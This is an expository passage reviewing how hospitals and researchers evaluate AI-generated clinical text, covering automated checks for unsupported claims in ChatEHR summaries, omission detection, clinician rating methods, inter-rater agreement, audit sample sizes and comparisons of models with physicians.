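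*Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* compares a model's work with physicians' own, which the Kenyan study did not do. At a Dutch academic hospital, eight clinicians scored 292 pairs of summaries without knowing which version a physician had written. Both reviewers of a pair trusted the physician's version in 95.5% of cases and the model's in 85.3%, and they rejected 3.1% of the model's. The physicians' 95.5% is a realistic standard for judging the model's 85.3%. The model's summaries were less complete, about as correct and more concise.

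The main obstacle in hospitals is the time it takes to read a record. In *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025), 25 clinicians checked 13,290 statements from summaries of hospital stays, with three clinicians judging each statement. This took 1,618 hours, or nearly two and a half minutes per judgement. The model-written summaries contained a median of 28 separate claims, so checking one summary at that rate would take a physician more than an hour. The patients in *VeriFact* had a median of 25 notes each, compared with 400 in the Stanford sample that Cahoon and colleagues used.

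### Counting unsupported claims at Stanford

Stanford does this reading with software that Shah and colleagues adapted from VeriFact. They apply it to summaries, the most common request made to ChatEHR.

The software cuts both the summary and the patient's record into overlapping pieces of 500 characters, roughly 80 words each. VeriFact itself can split a text more finely, into single claims. The software turns every piece into an embedding and, for each piece of the summary, finds up to 200 pieces of the record closest to it in meaning. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then decides whether those passages state or clearly support every clinically relevant fact in the summary piece. If they don't, the model explains in a sentence or two which facts lack support.

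A model then uses a second prompt to sort these facts into hallucinations, which correspond to nothing in the record, and inaccuracies, which contradict it. Suppose a summary dates the broken-hip patient's stent to last year and adds that she is allergic to penicillin. If the record dates the stent to two months ago and lists no allergy, the software counts two unsupported claims, an inaccuracy (the stent date) and a hallucination (the allergy).

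The team ran the check on a 10% sample of sessions from 9 September to 1 December 2025, which contained 719 summaries. The summaries had an average of 2.33 unsupported claims each (1.60 inaccuracies and 0.73 hallucinations), and half had two or more. The July pilot was slightly worse, with an average of 2.49 across 447 summaries. Staff who reviewed the pilot's errors by hand found mostly events in the wrong order, confused numbers, actions attributed to the wrong person and misunderstandings of the overall plan, such as mistaking a lung investigation for a heart investigation.

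The count could be too low because an explanation of one or two sentences may not cover all the faults in a piece that has several. It could also be too high. The software may count a fact twice if it falls where two pieces overlap, and it will label a true statement a hallucination if the supporting passage is not among the 200 it retrieved. The prompt also classes anything that requires outside medical knowledge to infer as unsupported, so a sensible clinical inference adds to the total.

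### Do the counts contradict the ratings?

ChatEHR's users gave a thumbs-up to 72.6% of the patient-history summaries they rated, although half of all summaries contained two or more unsupported claims. If the rated summaries are as faulty as the rest, nearly a third of those that users liked contain at least two unsupported claims, even if every thumbs-down went to a summary with that many. The thumbs-down would then account for 27% of the rated summaries, leaving another 23% with two or more unsupported claims and a thumbs-up.

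This is not a contradiction, because the comments from Brussels and San Diego show that a thumbs-up does not mean the user checked the summary and found no errors. A clinician who wants to know why a patient came in may find a summary useful even if it names the wrong author for one of the notes. But the clinician may also have missed a serious error. The published figures cannot distinguish these cases, because Shah and colleagues report the number of unsupported claims but not the software's scores for their potential harm. In the San Diego test, Kahl and colleagues found a summary that changed a patient's moderate aortic stenosis (a narrowed heart valve) to severe. That mistake could change the treatment, yet it would count as one unsupported claim, the same as a wrong author.

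Stanford could test the relationship by running the check on summaries that users rated and comparing the results for those with a thumbs-up and those with a thumbs-down. The existing sample of 719 summaries is too small for this, because at a feedback rate of 1.6% only about 12 of them would have a rating. But if summaries make up 30% of rated answers, as they do of all answers, about 360 of the 1,196 ratings that Unell and colleagues analysed are for summaries.

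### How well the software agrees with physicians

Shah and colleagues do not report how often physicians agree with their version of the check, so the best evidence is Chung and colleagues' test of the original version. They took the records of 100 patients from a public collection of intensive care data and had Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, summarise each hospital stay. The same model then put each claim into one of three categories: supported by the record, contradicted or only partly supported by it, or not addressed in it. The model's verdict matched the physicians' consensus on 88.8% of single claims and 92.7% of whole sentences.

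Physicians agreed with one another on 88.5% of the claims and 84.7% of the sentences. Chung and colleagues suggest from this that the software checks facts better than the average clinician. The comparison gives the software an advantage, because it is easier to agree with a majority of three than with another individual. Most claims in these summaries were also true to the record, so even a checker that approved every claim would have agreed with the physicians most of the time. On claims that at least one physician had marked "not supported", physicians agreed only about a third of the time.

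A check that agrees with physicians on 88.8% of claims disagrees with them on about three claims in a 28-claim summary. That is more than the 2.33 unsupported claims that Stanford's ChatEHR check counts in an average summary. The ChatEHR check uses a newer model and should do better, but until physicians have tested it, 2.33 is more useful as a baseline for later months than as an error rate.

The model's verdict can also depend on the order in which the software lists the evidence. One claim in the test was that a patient had become confused because he took Ambien, a sleeping pill, instead of methadone. The software retrieved seven facts, including a nurse's note that he had taken the Ambien and physicians' notes that attributed his confusion to an infection. The model rejected the claim when the software listed the facts by relevance, but accepted it when the software listed them by date.

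Another weakness is that the software treats the record as true. It will pass a summary that repeats a wrong diagnosis copied and pasted through the notes, and it will fail a correct statement that nobody has written down, such as the Brussels remark about palliative care.

### Why software misses omissions

VeriFact and ChatEHR's check both test whether the record supports what a summary says. Neither looks for omissions, so both would pass the answer that left out the clopidogrel.

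Models are bad at judging whether anything is missing. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested this on notes of the kind that AI scribes write from recordings of consultations. The test used 500 pairs of notes, each a sound note and a copy with one error. Eight differently designed checkers read the transcript and scored both notes. When the copy had an added or altered detail, the checkers scored it below the original 79% to 94% of the time. When the copy lacked a fact, they did so only 50% to 63% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Rewording the instructions and taking a vote among several answers did not make the checkers usable.

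Fox and colleagues suggest that the models fail because an omission leaves no text to examine. They got better results by having the software list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. Checking whether a note mentions clopidogrel, for example, is much easier than checking whether anything is missing. One version of this method flagged 25% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 3% of sound notes. Another flagged 37% and 6%, respectively. Both versions failed when the missing fact appeared in another section of the note, although a reader might need it in its proper place.

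### Labelling errors by type and seriousness

Physicians can find omissions by checking a note against its transcript in both directions. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) set out a procedure for this and tested it on 450 notes that GPT-4 wrote from transcripts of mock consultations with a family doctor. Two physicians compared every sentence of a note with the transcript to find hallucinations, and every sentence of the transcript with the note to find omissions. A senior clinician settled their disagreements.

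They sorted hallucinations into four types. The examples here are from the broken-hip case:

| Type | What the model does | Example | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | States something the source does not contain | "She is allergic to penicillin." | 82 |
| Negation | Denies a relevant fact in the source | "She has never had a stent." | 56 |
| Contextual | Mixes up unrelated topics | "She takes apixaban for her hip." | 33 |
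| Causality | Gives a cause the source does not give | "Low blood pressure made her fall." | 20 |

The physicians labelled omissions by what was missing: details of the current problem, the patient's background (including medicines and allergies), or explanations and plans. The missing clopidogrel counts as patient background. They called an error major if it could change the diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected.

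Asgari and colleagues found hallucinations in 1.47% of the notes' sentences and omissions of 3.45% of the transcripts' sentences. They stress that hallucinations were more often major, at 44% against 17% of omissions. But omissions were so much more common that the 450 notes had 286 major omissions and 84 major hallucinations. A hospital that wants to prevent harm should therefore look at least as hard for omissions as for hallucinations.

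The framework then grades the risk of each kind of error by combining its likelihood with its worst consequence, as manufacturers do for medical devices. Permanent paralysis of one patient would count as a "major" consequence, the second highest of five grades. The highest, "catastrophic", is for deaths or lasting disability among several patients.

The labels also help a team see whether a change has worked. Across 25 notes, a more detailed prompt reduced major omissions from 24 to 10 and major hallucinations from 4 to 1. Having the model extract a list of facts before writing the note increased major hallucinations from 4 to 25. Listing facts evidently helps software check a note more than it helped this model write one. The study used a version of GPT-4 from June 2023, so it tests the method more than current models. All its authors worked for Tortus AI, whose product writes such notes.

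Transcripts in this study averaged 110 sentences, short enough for a physician to read in full. In a hospital record with 400 notes, most facts should be left out of a summary, and it is hard to find the few that were wrongly omitted. *OmitEHR* (2026) describes software that ranks possible omissions so that a clinician needs to judge only the top few. Two clinicians reviewed its ten highest-ranked candidates for each of 25 summaries of hospital stays. At least one clinician confirmed 56% of the 250 candidates as clinically meaningful, and both confirmed 28%. For a more conventional check with GPT-5-mini, the figures were 33% and 7%.

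In 24 of the 25 summaries, both clinicians confirmed at least one omission. This suggests that meaningful omissions are very common, though the clinicians disagreed about half of the confirmed candidates. A list of ten also doesn't show how many omissions the software failed to rank highly.

### Testing models on a hospital's own records

Hospitals can also audit answers before any clinician has used them. *“Small” Large Language Models in the Hospital* (2026) reports a test of six small open models, with 8 to 24 billion weights, on French-language records at Lausanne University Hospital. The hospital chose small open models because it could not send patient data to outside companies and had limited computing power. In the table, an F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model finds most of the right items and few wrong ones.

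| Task | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Find two planted sentences about a purple dinosaur | 500 discharge letters, half with the sentences | Best F1 above 0.99 |
| Find names, dates and other personal details | 3,687 documents | Best F1 0.34 |
| Find side effects of cancer immunotherapy | 400 discharge letters | Best F1 0.35 |
| Translate letters into English | 20 letters | Invented content in 0 to 11 letters, depending on the model |
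| Suggest diagnoses and treatments | 10 neurology cases | No model rated "satisfied" on any criterion |

The models could find a sentence but could not reliably interpret a letter. One of the six answered "John Doe" whenever the researchers asked it for a name. An older and much simpler kind of language model, which the hospital had trained on its own documents, scored 0.94 for personal details.

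Clinicians found invented content in 11 of 20 translations by Meditron3-Phi4, a version of the general model Phi4 with extra medical training, but in only two of Phi4's. The researchers think the extra training damaged other abilities. They also found that it had limited the length of the model's answers, which cut long translations short.

The clinicians also disagreed with the automatic scores. Software that compared the meaning of each translation with the original ranked Phi4 first, but the clinicians were lukewarm about Phi4 and preferred three other models. This is a reason to distrust the automatic scores for summaries of discharge letters, because nobody checked those summaries by hand. The scores were low for all six models, but they measured shared wording, so a good summary in different words would also have scored badly.

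These results do not apply to larger models, or to small ones given examples to follow or a retrieval system. The procedure is more useful to other hospitals than the results are. It involves defining the task and the errors that matter, collecting local records, scoring the answers on several criteria, and studying the failures before trying again.

The researchers argue that ten cases are enough to show that a model is unfit for clinical decisions, and they are right if the model fails in most of them. Twenty good answers are much weaker evidence that a model is safe. Mistral-small's 20 translations contained nothing invented, but a model that produces invented content in one translation out of eight would still have about a 7% chance of producing none in 20.

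### How many answers to review

If reviewers find no harm in 300 randomly chosen answers, the true rate of harmful answers could still be as high as about 1%, by the usual 95% standard. The chance that n random answers include no harmful one is (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the share of all answers that are harmful. At a rate of 1%, that chance is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, and it is smaller at higher rates. The upper limit is approximately 3/n, so reviewers would have to find no harm in about 3,000 answers to bring it down to 0.1%. In Kenya, none of the 67 patients whose final notes contained harmful advice was found to be injured, which is compatible with an injury rate of up to about 4%, even if the follow-up missed nobody.

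A hospital may also want to know whether a new model or prompt has made things worse. To compare a rate p₁ in one period with a rate p₂ in the next, the number of answers to review in each period is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% when nothing has changed, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. For a rise from 1% to 2%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.0295 / 0.0001, or about 2,300 answers per period. A doubling is easier to detect when the error is common:

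| Rise in the rate | Answers to review in each period |
|---|---|
| 8% to 16% | about 260 |
| 3% to 6% | about 750 |
| 1% to 2% | about 2,300 |
| 0.1% to 0.2% | about 23,500 |

At ten minutes per answer, 2,300 reviews would take a physician more than 380 hours. The formula also assumes that the answers are independent, but answers to the same clinician or from the same ward tend to resemble each other. Agweyu and colleagues therefore planned a sample twice as large as the formula requires. Few hospitals will review that many answers every month, so physicians' audits can track common errors but will usually miss a doubling in the rate of a rare one.

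Software can reduce the number of answers physicians need to review, provided they check some of the answers it passes as well as some it flags. In a hypothetical example, software checks 1,000 answers and flags 200. Physicians review 50 of the flagged answers and find 30 faulty, then review 50 of the passed answers and find five faulty. This suggests about 120 faulty answers among the 200 flagged and 80 among the 800 passed, for an overall rate of 20%. If the physicians had reviewed only flagged answers, they could not have estimated how many of the passed answers were faulty.

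*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) argues for continuing such reviews even after software has agreed well with experts. It cites a study of empathic communication in which agreement between a model and experts ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 criteria, where 1 is perfect agreement. Good agreement on one criterion therefore does not reliably predict good agreement on another. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) points out that software that judges well in one hospital may not do so in another. It suggests first running the software on real cases without showing clinicians the results.

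The checking software can also change when its supplier updates the underlying model, and staff could mistake this for a change in the clinical tool. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) recommends regularly running the checking software on a fixed set of cases with known answers and investigating if the results shift by more than 5%. ChatEHR's set could consist of old summaries in which physicians have already counted the unsupported claims.

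## Studies of whether clinicians' ratings measure accuracy, relevance and harm

Physicians score the answers sampled in audits and supply the verdicts that hospitals use to test their checking software. How informative these judgements are depends on the form in which clinicians give them and on whether other clinicians would agree. In the studies described here, researchers recruited clinicians to score answers, which avoided the low feedback rates seen on wards.

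### Thumbs, scales, rubrics and preferences

Suppose that a physician who knows about the clopidogrel reviews the answer that the anaesthetist received. The physician could record an opinion in four ways:

| Instrument | What the physician might record | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | Thumbs-down | The reason, and how serious the fault is |
| Numerical scale from 1 to 5 | 2 | Which fault lowered the score |
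| Rubric rating from −2 to +2 | Accuracy +2, relevance +2, completeness −2, harmlessness −2 | Faults that no criterion covers |
| Pairwise preference | A preference for another answer, which mentions clopidogrel | Whether either answer is safe |

A numerical scale has more steps than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but one reviewer's 3 may be another's 4 unless each number has a written definition. Rubric ratings, which score an answer on named criteria, keep the most information but take the most time. Averaging the scores loses much of that information. The four scores in the table average zero, which makes a dangerous answer look mediocre.

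A pairwise preference is a judgement of which of two answers is better. Reviewers don't have to decide what a score of 3 means, and the method suits a hospital that is comparing two prompts or models. But if both answers wrongly left out a drug such as clopidogrel, the reviewer would still have to choose one, and the record would show it as the better answer.

### How researchers collected ratings up to 2024

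Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues (2024), in *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare*, reviewed 142 studies in which people had judged the output of language models. They found that researchers had measured 17 qualities, including accuracy, relevance, comprehensiveness, clarity, empathy and harm. They grouped these under five headings (quality, understanding, expression, safety and trust) and named their framework QUEST after the initials.

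Many of the studies used Likert scales, on which each number stands for a degree of quality or agreement. Few reported the instructions they gave reviewers. The studies were especially inconsistent in how they measured harm. Some asked reviewers a yes-or-no question about whether an answer contained potentially harmful information, while others had them score the likelihood and severity of harm separately. A harm rate from one study therefore often cannot be compared with a harm score from another.

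The studies were also small. Those on decision support for clinicians had a median of two reviewers and 22 answers. If reviewers find nothing harmful in 22 answers, the true rate of harmful answers could still be almost 13%. Only 41 of the 142 studies (29%) reported that reviewers were blinded to whether a person or a model had written an answer, and 80 gave no information about blinding.

For clinical uses, Tam and colleagues recommend at least 130 answers and six reviewers. They took the figure of 130 from the upper range of sample sizes in earlier studies, rather than calculating it from the harm rate a hospital needs to detect. It is still a large improvement, since finding no harm in 130 answers rules out a rate above about 2.3%. They also recommend that reviewers score a small batch, discuss their differences and revise the guidelines, repeating this until their agreement reaches a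 Cohen's kappa of 0.7. Only five of the 142 studies had used this statistic.

### How far two physicians agree

Cohen's kappa measures how much two reviewers agree beyond what chance would produce. The correction matters a great deal when harm is rare. Suppose two physicians each review the same 100 answers and each flag five as harmful, but only one of those answers is the same:

| | Second physician flags it | Second physician passes it |
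|---|---|---|
| **First physician flags it** | 1 | 4 |
| **First physician passes it** | 4 | 91 |

They agree on 92 of the 100 answers, which sounds excellent. But two people who each flagged five answers at random would both flag an answer 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time and both pass it 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of the time, so they would agree on 90.5% by luck. Kappa divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

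κ = (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.16.

For kappa to reach the 0.7 that Tam and colleagues recommend, four of the five answers each physician flagged would have to be the same. If harm were common and each physician had flagged 50 answers, the same 92% agreement would give a kappa of 0.84. A low kappa can therefore result from harm being rare as well as from careless reviewing, but here the physicians did disagree about eight of the nine answers that either of them flagged.

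The disagreement also affects the harm rate that a hospital reports. Each physician alone would report 5%. The rate is 9% if the hospital counts answers that either physician flagged, and 1% if it counts only those that both flagged. Two hospitals with equally safe models could therefore publish harm rates that differ ninefold.

Discussion between reviewers usually raises kappa, a measure of their agreement, but doesn't guarantee that they are right. If a junior physician defers to a senior one, agreement rises even when the junior physician had spotted a real danger. The scores that reviewers gave before the discussion are therefore worth keeping.

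### Do clinicians prefer the safer answer?

MOOVE (Massive Open Online Validation and Evaluation) is an online platform where clinicians both compare and score answers from language models, so one method can be checked against the other. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 26,804 preferences from more than 736 clinicians in over 28 countries. The clinicians chose the better of two answers without knowing which of 13 models had written them. The questions had a median length of 46 words and included case descriptions, requests to interpret a result and direct questions about treatment.

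They also scored answers from −2 to +2 on criteria such as harmlessness and accuracy. A strong answer gets +2, a good one with minor issues +1 and a mixed one 0. A score of −1 means the answer has notable issues that could mislead or leaves out key constraints, and −2 means it is dangerous or materially misleading. Elhassan and colleagues count any score of −1 or below as a failure.

For 5,168 comparisons, about a fifth of the total, they had the data needed to set a clinician's choice against the same clinician's scores for both answers. They report how often the preferred answer scored lower than the rejected one, which they call the contradiction rate, and how often it scored no higher. Subtraction gives the rest:

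| Criterion | Preferred answer scored higher | Equal scores | Preferred answer scored lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |
| Clinical reasoning | 58.5% | 39.1% | 2.4% |
| Handling of uncertainty | 54.7% | 41.3% | 4.0% |

In the study by Elhassan and colleagues, clinicians chose the less harmful answer 93% of the time when the two harmlessness scores differed, and the more accurate answer 97% of the time when the accuracy scores differed. The paper nevertheless concludes that preference is a poor proxy for safety, emphasising that the preferred answer had no advantage in harmlessness in 46% of comparisons. Nearly all of those were ties. In 19.8% of comparisons, the preferred answer had no advantage on any of the safety criteria.

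Two answers can tie on safety without contradicting the clinician's preference for one of them. If both are safe, the clinician has to choose on other grounds. The clinician also chooses one when both are dangerous, and the danger then shows up only in the rubric scores.

The 93% figure is probably too high, because the clinician who chose an answer also scored it. People who like something tend to rate it highly on everything, which psychologists call the halo effect. A fairer test would have one group of clinicians choose the answers and another group score them.

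### How much of a preference is style?

Elhassan and colleagues also tried to predict each choice from different kinds of information about the two answers. They measured the quality of the predictions with a pseudo-R², which is 0 if the information is no help and 1 if it predicts every choice perfectly:

| Information used | Pseudo-R² |
|---|---|
| Safety: scores for accuracy and harmlessness | 0.551 |
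| Surface: length, and scores for clarity and completeness | 0.588 |
| Behaviour: refusing to answer, or referring the case to someone else | 0.0002 |
| All of these | 0.731 |

They divide each of the first three figures by the sum of the three, and so attribute 48.3% of the explained preference to safety and 51.6% to surface features. Safety's share was only 33.6% in urology and 42.2% in surgery.

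Safety and surface features overlap more than these shares suggest. Their separate shares add up to more than 1, but together they explain only 0.731, so much of what predicts a choice is common to both. This could happen if clear answers also tend to be correct, or if there is a halo effect. Surface features add about 0.18 to what the safety scores explain, and the safety scores add about 0.14 to what surface features explain.

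The analysis also treats completeness as a surface feature, which is odd because an omission can be dangerous. If a clinician rejects an answer because it omits clopidogrel, the analysis could count that choice as one about presentation. The true influence of style is therefore probably smaller than 51.6%.

Length is a better example of style, and clinicians tended to prefer longer answers. Elhassan and colleagues report that longer answers failed on harmlessness 50% of the time and shorter ones 23%. Both figures are higher than the failure rate of any model they list (the highest is 18.0%), so the two analyses evidently used different data or counting methods. These percentages are too doubtful to rely on, but clinicians may well prefer longer answers even when they are no safer. That would matter all the more because developers also train models on preferences.

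### Ranking the models

To turn votes into a ranking, Elhassan and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, a method from 1952 that gives every competitor one score. In its usual form, if two language models have scores a and b, the probability that a clinician prefers the first one's answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)).

GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, had the highest score, 0.82, and OpenAI's older GPT-4o had the lowest, −0.70. With a difference of 1.52, clinicians would be expected to prefer GPT-OSS's answer to GPT-4o's about 82% of the time. They would be expected to prefer it to the answer from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored 0.73, only 52% of the time.

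A computer finds the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. It can therefore rank two models that nobody compared directly, as long as comparisons with other models connect them. The predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 1 to every score would leave the predictions unchanged. The model with the highest score may therefore still often give dangerous answers.

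Six of the twelve models with published scores illustrate how loosely preference and failure rates are connected:

| Model | Preference score | Mean harmlessness | Harmlessness failures | Accuracy failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.82 | 0.82 | 18.0% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.73 | 0.92 | 7.2% | 5.1% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.41 | 1.16 | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Meditron | −0.25 | 0.93 | 14.8% | 0.0% |
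| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.53 | 1.19 | 6.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | −0.70 | 0.83 | 15.7% | 35.4% |

Mean ratings also don't show how often a model fails. Gemini 2.5 Flash and the Meditron version of Llama have almost the same mean harmlessness rating, but the Meditron version failed twice as often.

Elhassan and colleagues report a correlation of −0.61 between preference and harmlessness failures across the models, but they do not specify whether "preference" means the score or the rank. If it means the score, the models that clinicians preferred failed less often, which would undercut the paper's title. If it means the rank, where 1 is the best, the preferred models failed more often. The scores and failure rates printed in the paper give a correlation of −0.06, which supports neither reading. With only twelve models, this estimate is imprecise, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6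 to 0.5.

The paper's main example is also weaker than it looks. It compares the 18.0% failure rate of the model with the highest preference score to the 7.2% rate of "a more conservative model". That second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had the next-highest preference score, and the two scores' confidence intervals overlap.

Another difficulty is that the models did not answer the same questions. Clinicians in each specialty chose models relevant to their work, and only models that can read images received electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity). GPT-4o failed on 53.3% of those cases, which may partly explain its poor record.

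The data show that a preference score is no substitute for a failure rate, though they don't show that clinicians favour dangerous models or which of these models is the safest. Clinicians liked GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.5 Flash about equally, but their harmlessness scores gave failure rates of 18.0% and 7.2%. Some of that gap may come from the difference in questions, but the preference scores alone would not have revealed the gap. *I Can't Believe It's Not Safer*, an earlier workshop paper by the same group, reached the same conclusion from 18,685 preferences. It used the same platform, so it is not an independent confirmation.

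### Failure rates by specialty

The overall figures also conceal very large differences between kinds of case:

| Kind of case | Answers | Failed on harmlessness or accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ECGs | 1,226 | 89.9% |
| Pathology | 1,360 | 38.2% |
| Diagnostics | 52 | 34.6% |
| Reproductive health | 2,084 | 3.6% |
| Endocrinology | 218 | 0.5% |
| General surgery | 41 | 0% |

Elhassan and colleagues call the worst areas "no-go zones", though they caution that the figures describe this collection of questions, not the specialties. The endocrinology questions averaged 16 words, while those from intensive care averaged 98 and typically involved several constraints. The zero for general surgery comes from only 41 answers, so the true rate could be as high as 7%. The ECG result is stronger evidence because it comes from more than a thousand answers. It shows that the models tested, which included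 GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, could not read ECGs reliably. Newer models may do better, but a hospital would have to test them separately on images to find out.

### The adjusted ranking

Elhassan and colleagues propose correcting the votes by reversing any in which the clinician preferred one answer but scored the rejected one higher for harmlessness or accuracy. When they refitted the Bradley-Terry model to the corrected votes, the ranking of several models changed.

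The contradiction rates imply that this rule would reverse at most about 6% of the votes for which both sets of scores exist. It would not change any ties, including those between two dangerous answers. It also ignores the size of the difference in scores, so it would reverse a vote for an answer scored +1 over one scored +2, just as it would reverse a vote for a dangerous answer over a safe one. The result is still a ranking, and the top model may fail often.

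A hospital would do better to set a maximum failure rate for each task, exclude the models that exceed it, and use preferences to choose among the rest. To do this, it needs only the failure rates for each criterion and specialty, which Elhassan and colleagues rightly urge researchers to publish.

### Potential harm in radiation oncology

A model's failure rate is easier to interpret when the same reviewers have also judged answers by people. In *Comparative Evaluation of a Medical Large Language Model*, Dennstädt, Schmerder and colleagues (2025) had radiation oncologists at European hospitals write down questions from their daily work that they would ask an AI assistant. The researchers collected 133 questions in 2024 and picked 50 at random. Three senior radiation oncologists answered each one, and so did Llama3-OpenBioLLM-70B, an open medical model that the researchers ran on a desktop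 computer.

The physician who had submitted a question then received the four answers in random order without their sources. The physician scored each from 1 to 5 for quality, marked whether it could be harmful if someone used it in a clinical decision, and guessed whether a person or an AI had written it.

| | Senior oncologists | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Mean quality | 3.63 | 3.38 |
| Potentially harmful | 19 of 150 (13%) | 8 of 50 (16%) |
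| Source guessed correctly | 78% | 72% |

The differences in quality and harm were not statistically significant. But the study used only 50 questions, so the model's harm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8 percentage points lower than the oncologists' to 15 points higher. The study therefore doesn't establish that the model was as safe as the oncologists. Dennstädt and colleagues advise against using such models as general assistants in the clinic for now.

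The model's 16% would look alarming without the oncologists' 13% for comparison. Either senior specialists give potentially harmful advice in about one answer in eight, or the reviewers marked too many answers as harmful. The three specialists gave 50 answers each and had four, seven and eight marked as harmful, so one of them had as many as the model.

The reviewers had asked these questions because they wanted help with them, and some were still in specialist training. They were the best judges of relevance, since only they knew what they needed, but they may not have been good judges of whether a specialist's answer was correct. A second physician also reviewed each answer, but the paper gives no kappa for agreement between the paired reviewers.

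The blinding did not work well either. The model's answers were longer, with a median of 36 words against 17, and reviewers could usually tell which answers were the model's. Scores could therefore have been affected by whether a reviewer distrusted AI or was impressed by it.

### When the model may know more than the reviewer

On MOOVE, clinicians agreed with one another less about accuracy than about harmlessness, although accuracy ought to be more objective. A reviewer can often recognise reckless advice without knowing the right answer, but has to know it to check accuracy. As models improve, more of their answers will be beyond what a given reviewer knows.

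Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, compared five models with 51 Kenyan doctors on 507 short cases written by nurses. More than half of the doctors had less than a year's experience. Six family physicians, each with at least ten years' experience, scored the answers from 1 to 5, where a higher score is always better:

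| Criterion | Doctors | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with guidelines | 2.86 | 4.25 to 4.72 |
| Few omissions of critical information | 2.58 | 4.16 to 4.68 |
| Low severity of possible harm | 3.16 | 4.29 to 4.68 |
| Low likelihood of harm | 3.68 | 4.54 to 4.81 |
| Understands and addresses the question | 2.99 | 4.32 to 4.74 |
| Little unnecessary information | 4.28 | 4.25 to 4.35 |

A hospital that marked models down for departing from these doctors' answers would have penalised many of the models' best answers.

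The study's design favoured the models, however. The doctors wrote by hand, as if advising a nurse who already knew the basics, and their median answer was 100 words long. The researchers told the models to answer as a professor of primary healthcare, and the models' median answers ranged from 377 to 1,015 words. Long answers leave less out, and the family physicians gave them much the same marks as the doctors' answers for avoiding unnecessary information. A nurse with a patient waiting might find a 1,000-word answer less relevant than the physicians did.

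The family physicians worked in pairs, and the two members of a pair often disagreed. Mwaniki and colleagues measured this with a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for scores that are close. It ranged from 0.07 to 0.55 for the doctors' answers, depending on the criterion, and from −0.10 to 0.40 for the models'. The models' values are low partly because kappa tends to be low when almost every answer gets a similar score, as in the worked case. Random disagreement is unlikely to produce gaps of one or two points between the doctors' and models' scores across hundreds of cases. If all six physicians preferred long, well-organised answers, that could produce some of the gap, and no measure of agreement would detect it.

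Here, at least, experienced physicians could recognise when an answer was better than one a junior doctor had written. Microsoft's diagnostic study, published in *Science* in October 2026, suggests that even experienced reviewers might struggle with hard cases. *SDBench*, by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, describes the method. The model or physician starts with a brief summary of a real case, asks questions, orders tests and commits to a diagnosis. Software supplies results from the full case report and makes up realistic ones for tests the report doesn't mention. It then compares the diagnosis with the one established in the report.

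Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, takes existing language models through a set diagnostic procedure. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an early version of the study, this procedure raised the models' accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points. In the newer results, reported in EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians correctly diagnosed 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians scored 47%.

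If hospital physicians with access to references judged MAI-DxO's diagnoses of the complex cases without knowing the correct ones, and accepted only those that matched their own, they would accept a correct diagnosis in at most 36% of cases. They would reject a correct diagnosis in at least 47% of cases, and the system would appear to be wrong most of the time. Real reviewers would do better, because people can recognise a diagnosis they had not thought of and look up whether it fits. They could also accept a wrong diagnosis because it seemed plausible.

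The physicians in the study worked alone, without the specialists they could have consulted in a hospital, and the journal's cases are unusually difficult. The 36% figure greatly understates how well physicians judge everyday questions. The study scored answers against a known diagnosis, which avoided relying on unreliable judges, and hospitals can sometimes do the same. A biopsy, a blood culture or an operation often settles the diagnosis days later, and staff can then return to the logged answer and mark it. Treatment choices are harder to mark this way, because nobody sees how the patient would have fared with the alternative.

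The strongest reason to keep clinicians as judges is that they know things about their patients and workplaces that models aren't given. Mwaniki and colleagues note that doctors adapt their advice to the medicines in stock, what patients can afford and how busy the clinic is, so a doctor's low score may reflect a sensible compromise rather than a gap in knowledge. In the audit of Nairobi clinics, a reviewer needed to know the city's altitude to see that an oxygen level of 95% could be normal. The physician in Brussels was able to confirm that colleagues were considering palliative care, although this was not in the notes.

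The Kenyan scores count somewhat against this argument. The family physicians also rated how well each answer took account of local culture and resources, giving the doctors 4.33 and the best model 4.86. Models evidently know a lot about Kenyan healthcare in general. But a written case includes only the circumstances its author thought to mention, and a reviewer from another clinic can't give a doctor credit for knowing, for example, that the local pharmacy has run out of a drug.

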